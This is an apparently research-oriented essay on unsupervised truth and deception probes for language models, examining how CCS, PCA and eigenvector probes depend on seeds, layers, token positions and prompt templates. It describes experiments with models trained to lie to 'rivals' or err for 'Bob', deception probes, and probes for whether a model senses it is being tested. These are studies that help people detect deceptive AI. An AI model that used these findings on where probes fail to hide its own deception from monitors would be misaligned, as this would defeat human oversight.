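Schouten and Bloem found that the top eigenvector matched CCS's accuracy almost exactly where CCS was reliable. Where CCS depended on the seed, the eigenvector's accuracy usually fell between those of the worst and best seeds. For example, it scored 82% on SNLI and 53% on COPA. These figures give little support to the idea that the best seed finds the "real" answer and the others are failed searches.

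Another version divides the variance of the displacements by that of the activations instead of subtracting it. This removes the built-in preference for strong features, but it can also remove the basis for choosing among features. In the toy case, v = −u for every pair, so the ratio is 2 for the truth, the distractor and every mixture of them. On real data the two versions generally performed alike, although the ratio version scored 73% on SNLI.

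VINC-S, EleutherAI's successor to CCS, also finds its probe by solving an eigenproblem, so it produces the same probe every time. Its developers wanted to avoid the many trials that CCS can need to produce a good probe. They tested it on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the context and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. They fitted probes to easy questions with Alice and measured how well the probes ranked harder questions with Bob. Averaged over layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the average activations of true and false statements and 0.611 for a version that used only variance and negation consistency. The developers did not consider 0.648 a convincing improvement, and they found that the negation-consistency term made the layer-averaged results worse.

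### COPA and the gap between eigenvalues

Solving an eigenproblem gives lower-ranked eigenvectors as well as the top one. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, the lower-ranked eigenvectors are more informative than the top one. CCS probes scored between 51% and 68% across seeds, so the activations contain useful information that most seeds miss.

Schouten and Bloem recognised the top eigenvector as a sentiment direction by reading the examples with the most extreme scores. For "The smoke alarm went off", the answer "I burnt my dinner" scored 3.1 and "I lit a candle" scored −2.2. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The unpleasant answer scored high in both pairs, although it is the more likely cause of the alarm and the less likely effect of the dinner. Pairs of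 emotionally neutral answers, such as a car accelerating or its door opening, scored close to zero.

The second eigenvector was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS seeds. But the objective does not favour plausibility over sentiment, so someone has to read the examples or use labels to find out which eigenvector corresponds to plausibility.

On Amazon reviews, the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the others, whereas on SNLI the eigenvalues are more even. Schouten and Bloem consistently found more even eigenvalues on the datasets where CCS varied with the seed, so a single calculation can reveal that several features are competing.

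A small gap also means that the choice of training questions can take over the role of the seed. Any finite set of pairs gives only an estimate of M. Suppose that the two leading eigenvalues are μ₁ and μ₂, and that sampling error adds a small number e linking their directions. The top eigenvector then rotates towards the other by an angle φ, where

tan 2φ = 2e/(μ₁ − μ₂).

With e = 0.05, the rotation is 3 degrees if the gap is 1, 13 degrees if it is 0.2 and 32 degrees if it is 0.05. Sampling error can also change the eigenvalues. If it reverses their order, the top direction switches from one feature to the other, as though the researcher had drawn a different seed. Collecting four times as many pairs roughly halves the error. But if the two eigenvalues are exactly equal in the whole population of questions, every mixture of the two directions is equally good, and the direction is non-identifiable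 however many pairs the researcher collects. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of the questions would show whether a reported direction is unstable.

A wide gap does not help if the dominant feature is the wrong one. Canavan and colleagues tested this on comments from a news site, using statements that a comment was toxic or sexually explicit. PCA has no random start, but when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, its answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The same was true of CCS and nearly every other method.

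They also tried combining many predictors, hoping that one would track the right feature. They took 128 or 256 random probes or principal components and added them one at a time, reversing the sign of any that did not agree with the existing group on more than half of the training examples. On the political statements, ensembles of principal components were the only method that did not follow political leaning more closely than factual accuracy when the prompt asked for accuracy. Across the other tests, the ensembles helped with some distractors but did not solve the problem.

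Combining CCS probes from different seeds would face a similar difficulty. Averaging reduces independent errors, but the probes' errors in the Alice experiment were correlated. Almost half of the probes followed Alice, so a vote among all 50 would give the correct topic for companies by a narrow margin, and another 50 seeds might reverse the result.

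## Dependence on layer, token position and prompt template

Two CCS runs that differ only in their random seed minimise the same loss on the same activations. Changing the layer, token position or prompt template changes the activations, which makes the loss a different function of θ with its own minimum. The best probe for one layer therefore need not resemble the best probe for the next. Running more seeds does not remove this dependence, and neither does solving for the direction as an eigenvector, because the solution is repeatable for a given set of activations but differs between sets.

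A model with 32 layers, two plausible token positions and nine prompt templates yields 576 sets of activations for the same questions. The rationale for CCS is that credences obey the laws of probability. This applies equally to all 576 sets and gives no reason to prefer any one.

### Comparing probes from different layers

Suppose activations have two entries and a later layer rotates each vector (x₁, x₂) by a quarter turn to (−x₂, x₁). A probe with weights (1, 0) at the earlier layer reads x₁. At the later layer, a probe needs weights (0, 1) to read x₁. The two weight vectors are at right angles, yet the probes return the same credence for every text. A later probe with weights (1, 0) points in the same direction as the earlier one but reads −x₂, which may be unrelated to x₁. In general, if the later activations are Ax for some invertible matrix A, the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ give the same scores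 on Ax as θ gives on x.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so a direction keeps its meaning if later layers don't change it. A high cosine similarity between probes from two layers therefore suggests that the model has carried a feature forward. A low similarity could mean either that the model has moved the same information to a new direction or that the probes detect different features. Even a high similarity would be hard to interpret between the encoder and decoder of a model such as UnifiedQA, because they have separate residual streams.

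Researchers can compare probes at different layers by their answers to the same questions, without knowing how the model transforms one layer's activations into the other's. For example, they can count how often probes at layers 10 and 25 give the same answer. Any measure that combines layers, such as a joint coherence score, likewise has to use the probes' outputs.

### Early, middle and late layers

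Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default but found that CCS was more accurate in the middle of the network for T5 and UnifiedQA. They took this as evidence that CCS does more than recover what the model is about to output, because a method that did only that should have worked best on the layers nearest the output.

In UnifiedQA, the prefix of absurdly answered questions did not harm CCS on the encoder but lowered its accuracy on the decoder from 81.0% to 73.5%. This 7.5-point drop was close to the 9.5-point drop for direct questioning. Without the prefix, the encoder and decoder probes differed by only about one point, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed that the decoder probe was much more fragile.

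The cause of the difference is less clear. Burns and colleagues fed the whole text, including the proposed answer, to the encoder for the encoder probe, but for the decoder probe they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder. The comparison therefore changed both how the input was arranged and where they read the activations. It also rests on one model, because the prefix had little effect on direct questioning of the others.

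Farquhar and colleagues found that probe accuracy on Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, did not depend much on the layer, though layer 30 was often a good choice. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion of a film review, probes at every layer they tested tended to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Choosing another layer therefore won't always stop a probe from predicting a distractor such as Alice's opinion.

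Supervised probes show more clearly how the meaning of a direction can change with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", giving an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. Probes from layers 5 and 20 would therefore agree on nearly every plain statement and disagree on nearly every negated one.

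The early probes probably detect whether a city and a country belong together and ignore the word "not". At layer 7, a direction that separates true from false statements, but with the labels reversed for negated ones, accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth. A general direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements accounted for 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

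The consistency loss would help prevent this error. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" mention the same matching city and country, so a probe that detects only the match gives both a high output, and the two outputs sum to nearly 2. CCS trained on such pairs should therefore avoid this probe, even in early layers. The loss does not protect against a feature that reverses within each pair.

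The best layer also depends on the question. In the same study, truth became easy to decode at later layers for arithmetic and for counting how many of five cities are in a given country than for simple facts about cities. Jayabahu found a similar delay in Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt stated a secret bit, a probe trained on labelled ally and rival conversations could read the bit by layer 4. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000.

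The choice of layer can even reverse a probe's predictions. Jayabahu trained some probes only on ally conversations, where the true bit and the prescribed answer coincide, and tested them on rival conversations. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to lie to rivals, the AUROC was 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and 0.056 at layer 32. In Jayabahu's layer-by-layer plots, every configuration that ended below chance had reached 1.000 at an earlier layer. A researcher who examined only one layer could have concluded that the probe read the truth or that it read the prescribed answer, depending on the layer.

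### Which token to read

The activations at a token depend on what the model is computing there, which may have little to do with whether the preceding statement is true. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested this by adding text after the answer and reading the activations at the new last token. If CCS detects truth in a general way, a few extra words should not matter much.

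Adding a suffix to the prompt made no difference to the accuracy of CCS on the encoder of UnifiedQA. On the last layer of GPT-J, adding a full stop was harmless, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. Eight layers earlier, CCS was more accurate with these two suffixes, but the two layers gave about the same accuracy with no suffix or only a full stop.

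Roger suggested that GPT-J builds up abstract information through its middle layers and then discards what it doesn't need to predict the next token. UnifiedQA's encoder doesn't predict the next token, and its last layer supplies information to the decoder. Burns replied that the result resembled the finding about intermediate layers and misleading prefixes. An experiment by Burns and colleagues on DeBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, also fits Roger's suggestion. They put "positive" or "negative" before each Amazon review and read the activations at the end of the review. CCS was still 93.7% accurate, about the same as when the answer came at the end.

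But supervised probes on GPT-J's last layer remained accurate with the distracting endings, so the layer still contained some information about truth. Roger could not explain this result. A plausible reason is that a direction in that layer's activations still represented truth but accounted for less of the variance, which would hurt CCS much more than a probe trained on labels.

Schouten and Bloem observed a shift of this kind in Llama-2-7b when they moved from the answer to the full stop after it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CCS (median of 30 seeds) and for the PCA method, which uses the direction in which the displacement vectors vary most.

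| Dataset | CCS, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, answer | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 92 | 100 | 56 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 99 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 93 | 94 | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Entailment bank | 86 | 93 | 82 | 86 |
| SNLI | 86 | 85 | 77 | 81 |
| COPA | 55 | 47 | 54 | 49 |

On the first three datasets, PCA fell from nearly perfect to nearly useless. The truth was still easy to decode, but from lower-ranked principal components. At the full stop, the second component was 97% accurate on the cities and 92% on the Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate on the comparisons.

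CCS lost little accuracy on the cities and Amazon reviews. This is one of the few results where its consistency requirement makes a large difference. Suppose that along one direction the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts vary independently, each with a variance of 4, so their difference has a variance of 8. Along the truth direction, the two scores are exact opposites with a variance of 1, so their difference has a variance of 4. PCA therefore chooses the first direction. CCS penalises it because both scores fall on the same side of zero in half of the pairs. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvector method, which maximises −2 times the mean product of the two scores, gives the first direction a value of 0 and the truth direction a value of 2. At the full-stop token, this method scored 93% on the comparisons, 99% on the cities and 93% on the Amazon reviews.

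Neither the answer token nor the full stop is the better probe position on every dataset. On SNLI, the worst of the 30 seeds scored 49% at the answer and 81% at the full stop. On the entailment bank, the worst seed scored 84% at the answer and 48% at the full stop, even though the median was higher at the full stop. Moving the probe by one token can therefore change whether the result depends on the seed.

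### One probe for all templates, or one for each

Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 templates for each dataset, taken or slightly adapted from earlier work, and measured how much accuracy varied among them. The standard deviation was 2.4 points for supervised probes, 3.2 for CCS, and 6.9 for direct questioning, or 6.1 after they adjusted its threshold.

Farquhar and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with TruthfulQA. They showed Chinchilla a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and built the contrast pair by adding "True" or "False". A second template, "literal", first told the model to interpret each question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths. A third, "professor", presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith and introduced what followed as the professor's responses. They took the wording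 from the original TruthfulQA paper to avoid designing a prompt that would produce the result they expected.

Accuracy was poor with the plain template and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. With those two, true and false answers also formed somewhat clearer groups in plots of Chinchilla's activations. Other models did not show the same pattern as clearly. Accuracy on T5 was mostly at chance with every template, while on its instruction-tuned version k-means did clearly better with the professor template. Picking the most accurate template requires labels, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that the theory of CCS gives researchers no basis for choosing one. They also argue that an instruction to read questions literally should not matter to a method that detects knowledge.

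These findings are compatible, partly because the two teams measured different things. Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each template, trained one probe on all of a dataset's templates together, and compared its accuracy on each. Farquhar and colleagues trained new probes for each template. A single probe can have similar accuracy across templates even when probes trained separately on each template would detect different features.

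For example, suppose that truth and a distractor each have a direction that stays the same across three templates. Truth has a strength of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6 in the three templates, and the distractor has a strength of 0.9 in all of them. An eigenvector method trained on each template separately returns the truth direction for the first two and the distractor direction for the third. Trained on all three together, it compares the average strengths, 1.03 and 0.9, and returns the truth direction. If the distractor's strength is 1.1 instead, separate training returns the truth direction only for the first template, and joint training returns the distractor direction for all three. The joint probe's accuracy is then about 50% on every template. A probe's accuracy can therefore vary little between templates even when the probe has found the wrong feature.

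The effect of rewording the prompt also depends on the questions. In film reviews, sentiment is so prominent that rewording rarely changes which feature is strongest. TruthfulQA asks questions on which people often hold false beliefs, so a small change in the prompt may change the strongest feature. When Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several on their other datasets, they saw no major effect in either direction.

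Calling the literal instruction irrelevant also assumes that it leaves the model's own assessment unchanged. Burns and colleagues state that CCS needs a model that is actively evaluating an answer, not just capable of evaluating it. An instruction to avoid myths might cause Chinchilla to evaluate the answers. In that case the instruction would have made the truth easier to decode, and the plain template's failure would not show a flaw in the probe. A supervised probe could help separate these explanations, since its accuracy on new questions should rise if the instruction makes the truth easier to decode, and stay the same if it only makes the truth more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues scored their supervised probe on its own training data, where a linear probe with enough dimensions can fit almost any labels, so their comparison does not show which explanation is right.

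### Penalising differences between paraphrases

A training objective can include the requirement that wording not affect a credence. EleutherAI did this in VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance). VINC looks for a direction along which scores vary widely overall, differ little between paraphrases of the same statement, and tend to have opposite signs for a statement and its negation. The variance requirement is necessary because a probe that gave every text the same score would satisfy the paraphrase requirement. EleutherAI compares paraphrases with the altered copies of photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers, such as a cropped picture of a dog, which has different pixels but still shows a dog.

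Subtracting the variance between paraphrases of the same statement can change which direction a variance-maximizing method selects. In a simplified example with two templates, each statement scores either 1 or −1 along the first direction and keeps its score when the template changes. Along the second direction, each statement scores 1.2 or −1.2, and its sign in one template is unrelated to its sign in the other. The overall variances are 1 and 1.44, so the method selects the second direction. Half of the 1.44 is variance between paraphrases. Subtracting it leaves 0.72, so the method then selects the first direction, whose variance is still 1.

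The penalty can only remove features that change with the wording. If every paraphrase of a prompt states Alice's opinion of a review, a probe for her opinion gives the same output each time and incurs no penalty. The sentiment direction that misled probes on COPA would also survive paraphrasing, since "His guests went hungry" is unpleasant in any wording. The penalty could also do harm if one template prompts the model to evaluate a statement and another does not, because a probe that read the model's evaluation correctly would give different outputs and be penalized.

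In the Alice and Bob test of the successor method, VINC-S, the best settings raised the layer-averaged AUROC only slightly, by less than 0.04, over a version with only variance and negation consistency. The paraphrases may not account for all of that gain because, as Schouten and Bloem note, the method also includes a term for labelled examples.

### The same dependence in supervised probes

Probes trained on correct labels also depend on context, so training without labels is not the source of the problem, though it makes the choice of template harder to settle. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Schouten, Bloem and two colleagues showed in 2025 that placing a premise before a statement can shift a truth probe's output for that statement. Some shifts of this kind are reasonable. Anyone told that the road is wet should become more confident that it has rained,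 so a probe whose output never changed with the premise could not be measuring credences.

An instruction to judge a statement adds no evidence about whether the statement is true, but it can change the direction a probe learns. *Testing the Limits* trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". Both sets read the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of directions had low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers, and for simple facts about cities they were almost at right angles. Three differently worded prompts that also asked the model to evaluate a statement produced directions close to those from "Is the following correct?".

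As with CCS probes, a large angle does not prove that two probes give different answers, so the researchers also tested the bare-statement probes on activations from the prompts with the instruction. Performance dropped sharply at particular layers on simple facts and their negations. It dropped substantially across layers on counting tasks, and less severely on arithmetic.

Further controls suggest that much of the change in direction comes from the token position at which the activations are taken. When the researchers kept the opening question but removed "Answer:", the last token was again the statement's full stop, and the directions were close to those for bare statements. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop barely changed the directions, so the colon itself was not responsible. With "Answer:" in place, even a meaningless opening such as "Green table running bright."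 moved the directions away from the original ones, though less than a request to evaluate the statement did. The model seems to represent truth differently when it processes a statement than when it prepares a reply.

The evaluation prompts also improved transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained bare statements, but they reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for an evaluation. The meaningless opening did not produce this improvement, so the content of the instruction mattered here.

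Jayabahu separated the effect of a template change on the activations from its effect on the probe fitted to them. The experiment used final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, with 1,000 conversations for each. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each wording, the AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across 14 wordings. A single probe trained under the remaining wording and applied unchanged to those 14 scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent effect of the wording therefore came from retraining the probe.

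Retraining can have such an extreme effect because the training data is ambiguous. Suppose a probe's score is αt + βa, where t is +1 or −1 for the true bit and a is +1 or −1 for the answer the model should give. For allies, t and a are equal, so the score is (α + β)t, and every probe with a positive sum classifies them perfectly. For rivals, a is −t, so the score is (α − β)t. A probe with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 ranks rival conversations correctly, and one with α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 ranks them in reverse. If the activations change slightly, retraining can produce the second probe instead of the first, with the same results on allies.

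The model's behaviour did not account for these swings. Under two of the wordings it deceived rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5%), but the retrained probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Among the 12 pairs of wordings with deception rates within five percentage points of each other, the median difference between the retrained probes' scores was 0.335. The median difference for the fixed probe was 0.025 across the 10 of those pairs where it could be compared.

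Keeping one probe fixed is not always better. Jayabahu did not test how the results depended on which wording supplied the fixed probe, and another choice might have given worse scores. On Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it, although probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both fixed and retrained probes. A gap between them indicates that the probe has changed, whereas a fixed probe's failure alone can mean either that the information is gone or that it has moved to another direction.

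The largest comparison of such choices, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), covers about 2,000 deception probes trained on Gemma-2-9B. Each probe learned to detect whether the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, had told the model to be honest or deceptive. The model's reply was the same factual statement in both cases, and the standard method left out its last five tokens so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. The researchers varied the pair of system prompts, the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens, then scored every probe on the same validation data. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how much of the variance in performance each choice explained.

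| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on which options the researchers compared. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 out of 42, leaving out the early layers where *Testing the Limits* found the greatest changes. Suppose performance varies with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts and 2 points across layers, and nothing else matters. Prompts then explain 64/68 of the variance, or 94%. If adding early layers raised the standard deviation across layers to 8 points, the prompts' share would fall to 50%, even though their effect hadn't changed. Natarajan and colleagues did test a wide range of prompts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 57 pairs covering different kinds of deception and different phrasings, including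 seven controls that described non-deceptive behaviour. The result is good evidence that the choice of training prompt can greatly affect performance, but not that layers and tokens have little effect.

With the standard prompts, the average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. These researchers used 150 labelled examples from three of the datasets to select a single better probe, which raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, and probes trained directly on labelled examples from a dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The information was therefore decodable in almost every case, and the researchers found it more successfully when the labels matched the task more closely. Without labels, someone choosing among CCS probes from different templates can compare only their losses, and a probe that tracks a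 prominent distractor can have the lowest loss.

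## Whether agreement between probes is evidence of a single credence variable

Someone without labels can still check whether probes agree with one another. If CCS probes with different seeds, layers and templates kept giving the same answers, it would be natural to conclude that they had all found one thing in the model, and that this thing was the model's credence. The argument has three premises:

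1. Separately trained probes give the same answers.
2. They would be unlikely to do so unless they tracked a single variable in the activations.
3. The best candidate for that variable is the model's credence.

The first premise is true in some experiments but not others, since probes trained from different seeds agree closely on film reviews but can disagree on harder inference tasks. Where it is true, the argument still depends on the other two premises.

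### A Bayesian example

Suppose a researcher trains two CCS probes, matches their signs, and finds that they give the same answer to nearly every question. Before comparing them, the researcher gave equal probability to three hypotheses: that training finds the model's credence, that it finds one prominent feature of another kind, or that many different solutions fit the loss and chance determines which one training finds. Under each of the first two, the probes would agree with probability 0.95, because training has only one solution to find. Under the third, they would agree with probability 0.2.

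| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of agreement | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credence variable | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| One salient feature of another kind | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Many rival solutions | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

With equal priors, Bayes' theorem divides each hypothesis's probability of agreement by the sum of these probabilities, 2.1. Agreement therefore lowers the probability of "many rival solutions" from 0.33 to 0.10. It cannot separate the credence hypothesis from the salient-feature hypothesis, because both predicted it equally well. Ten independent agreements would push the probability of "many rival solutions" below one in ten million, but the probability of the credence hypothesis would still not rise above 0.5. A researcher who starts out thinking credence six times as likely as a salient feature will still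 think so after any number of agreements.

Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement here, because it favours the third hypothesis by a factor of 16, while agreement counts against it by a factor of only 4.75. If probes trained from different seeds disagree, then training does not reliably settle on one variable. This can happen whether or not one of the candidate variables is a credence, so disagreement does not show that the model has no credence.

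The figure of 0.2 also needs justification, because probes can agree for reasons unrelated to a shared variable. An eigenvector method has no random start, so two runs on the same data agree with probability 1 under all three hypotheses, and their agreement is not evidence for any of them. CCS has a random start, but its loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. If this bias is strong, runs will usually agree even when thousands of other solutions satisfy the laws of probability just as well.

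### Seeds as witnesses

Ten people who read the same faulty thermometer will report the same temperature. CCS seeds are in a similar position, since they share the activations, the contrast pairs and the loss. A standard formula shows how little such repetition adds. If k measurements have equal variance and every two of them have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

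independent measurements. With ρ = 0.9, ten seeds are worth 1.10 independent ones and a hundred seeds are worth 1.11. More seeds can reveal whether the search gets stuck, but they cannot reveal an error that all the seeds have in common.

Testing new questions under the same prompt may add little evidence of a single credence variable. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Each direction was the difference between average activations under a prompt that announced a test and one that described ordinary use. Noël paired each of six test prompts with each of six ordinary-use prompts, giving 36 directions per model, and kept the task text identical throughout. Two directions from the same pair of prompts, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from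 different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a prompt pair's direction almost exactly.

Noël also estimated how reliably the scores ranked four Qwen models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.018 with one pair of prompts. It would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited new tasks, but to 0.541 with unlimited new prompts. These figures depend on how the prompts and tasks are built, and the directions are differences of means rather than CCS probes. In another group's published set, where the wording varied from item to item, a single item recovered the direction poorly.

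The 68-degree angle may also overstate the disagreement, because ordinary cosine similarity counts directions along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues found that activations varied appreciably along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. In one of their simulated datasets, ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 1% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while their covariance-weighted version explained at least 95% in every simulation.

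### When the probes agree on Alice

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues provides a real counterpart to the second hypothesis in the Bayesian example. They began each film-review prompt by introducing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after the review gave her opinion, which was "positive" for a random half of the reviews and "negative" for the rest. The prompt then asked "What do you think?" and ended with one of the two possible answers. Alice's opinions were random, so they carried no information about the reviews.

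CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS seeds did not split between two features as they had in the Banana experiment. A plot of the activations showed two main groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, with smaller groups for sentiment inside them. The model therefore represented both features, and all three methods detected the one that separated the activations more.

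The agreement held across seeds and at every layer the researchers tested, with similar results for yes/no questions, topic classification and T5, a separately trained model. In the instruction-tuned version of T5, a single mention of Alice's view had little effect. With five mentions, the probes mostly tracked her view, although the CCS probes still varied more between seeds. Someone who treated agreement as a sign of success would have trusted the probes more after Alice appeared in the prompt than before.

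As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may only be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the final answer. A prompt in which Alice says she loved or hated the film would help to test this. Either way, the probes agree because they track one variable, so premise 2 is true here and premise 3 is false.

### CCS, PCA and the contrast pairs

Agreement between CCS and PCA seems more impressive than agreement between seeds, because PCA has no consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two always agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. If one method is right with probability a and the other with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

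ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For accuracies of 90% and 80%, this is 74%.

Agreement above this level is weaker evidence than it looks, because differences in question difficulty also raise agreement. Suppose both methods answer every easy question correctly and 60% of hard ones, with independent errors on the hard ones. If half of the questions are easy, each method is 80% accurate overall, and the formula predicts 68% agreement. They will agree on 76%, and the extra eight points come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

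The excess agreement can also be greatest when both methods have failed. Suppose two probes each follow Alice on 95% of reviews. Each is right about the sentiment roughly half the time, so if their errors were independent, they would agree on about 50% of the reviews. But they must agree on at least 90%.

Another reason to discount this agreement is that the methods all use contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that PCA is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, which suggests that CCS's performance comes largely from the contrast pairs and rather little from the consistency loss. The displacement vectors mainly contain whatever reverses when the answer changes, and almost any standard method will find the largest part of it.

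The ratio slightly overstates how close PCA comes to CCS, since random guessing would already reach about 70% of CCS's accuracy. In the averages that Burns and colleagues report, PCA scores 20.1 points above chance and CCS scores 21.2, so PCA's gain is 95% as large. The difference also varies by model, with PCA 3.6 points better on RoBERTa and 3.3 points worse on UnifiedQA. The consistency requirement does matter in some cases. When Schouten and Bloem tested the probes at the full stop after an answer, CCS kept working on several datasets and PCA did not.

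Still, if Emmons is right about the typical case, CCS and PCA are close to a single source of evidence, because both use the same pairs and favour much the same directions. We should expect them to agree whenever one feature that reverses within the pairs is much larger than the others, whether that feature is truth or a character's opinion.

### Which kinds of agreement would count for more

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we have good reason to believe in something when several independent methods detect it, but warned that methods which only seem independent create an illusion of robustness. In 2018, Jonah Schupbach offered a useful criterion for independence, on which a new test is relevantly different if it could distinguish the favoured explanation from a rival that also accounts for the results so far.

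Brownian motion illustrates this. In 1827 Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains moving in water. One explanation was that the particles were alive. Watching more pollen could not have ruled this out, even with a different microscope in a different room. Brown then saw particles of glass and rock move in the same way, which that explanation did not predict.

For CCS, the possible variations run roughly from the weakest to the strongest as follows:

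| What changes | Rival explanation it can test | What the probes still share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The search got stuck | Activations, pairs and loss |
| Method | A quirk of one loss | Activations and pairs |
| Layer | A feature present at only one depth | The texts, and much of the information in them |
| Template | Something in the wording, such as Alice's opinion | The questions |
| Dataset | A feature tied to one task, such as sentiment | The model, and an answer key written by people |

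The order is only a guide, because how useful a variation is depends on the rival explanation being tested. With Alice in the prompt, changing the seed, the method or the layer would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer, but deleting one sentence from the template would have revealed the error.

Agreement between probes on separately trained models is hard to place in this ranking. It rules out a quirk of one network, but the models have usually learned from much of the same text, so they may share a prominent feature such as popular opinion. Their credences should also differ, because their knowledge differs. Suppose one model's own beliefs are right on 90% of questions and another's on 70%. Their beliefs can then match on at most 80% of the questions. If probes on the two models agreed on 95%, at least one probe could not be measuring its model's beliefs. Very close agreement between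 models therefore suggests that the probes are picking up a property of the text, such as whether an answer is the one most people would give.

### Transfer between datasets

The best evidence for convergence in the work of Burns and colleagues is that CCS probes transfer between datasets. They trained CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on every other. In most cases the transferred probe was competitive with one trained on the target dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points better than CCS without transfer. Training on film reviews gave similar results to training on topic classification. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find it.

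A probe that only detected favourable reviews could not tell whether a text is about a company or an album. A preference for one answer word could not explain the transfer either, since the answers are "positive" and "negative" in one dataset and "yes" and "no" in another. To see how much this helps, we can split the "salient feature" hypothesis from the Bayesian example into two equally probable parts, one for features tied to a single dataset and one for features common to all of them, such as whether an answer fits the text before it. We can then assume that transfer has probability 0.8 if the probe tracks credence or a common feature, and 0.1 otherwise.

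| Hypothesis | After agreement between seeds | After transfer as well |
|---|---|---|
| One credence variable | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| A salient feature common to all datasets | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| A salient feature tied to one dataset | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Many rival solutions | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With transfer, the probability that the probes track credence rises above 0.5, which agreement between seeds alone could not achieve. But the probes are still twice as likely to track credence as to track the common feature, the same ratio the researcher assumed at the start. Further transfer between ordinary benchmarks would not change that ratio, because on those benchmarks the correct answer is also the one that fits the context and the one most people would give.

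Successful transfer between datasets is weaker evidence of a single credence variable if Burns and colleagues chose each probe's sign on the test set, as they did in their main evaluations. A probe that scored true answers high on reviews and low on inference questions would then count as a success on both, whereas a credence variable should keep the same orientation. A stricter test would fix the sign on the training dataset and use it on every other dataset. If the sign had an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the nine new datasets, it would be right on all of them with probability 1 in 512, so passing would be substantial evidence of a common variable.

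*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how far wording alone could explain the transfer of supervised truth probes, using classifiers trained on the surface form of the statements, not the model's activations. On most truth datasets these classifiers did little better than chance, so wording alone seems to explain little of the transfer there. But a classifier trained on statements about cities was only 35% accurate on the negated versions. Reversing its sign after seeing the labels would raise this to 65%, and a classifier with no access to the model would seem to transfer.

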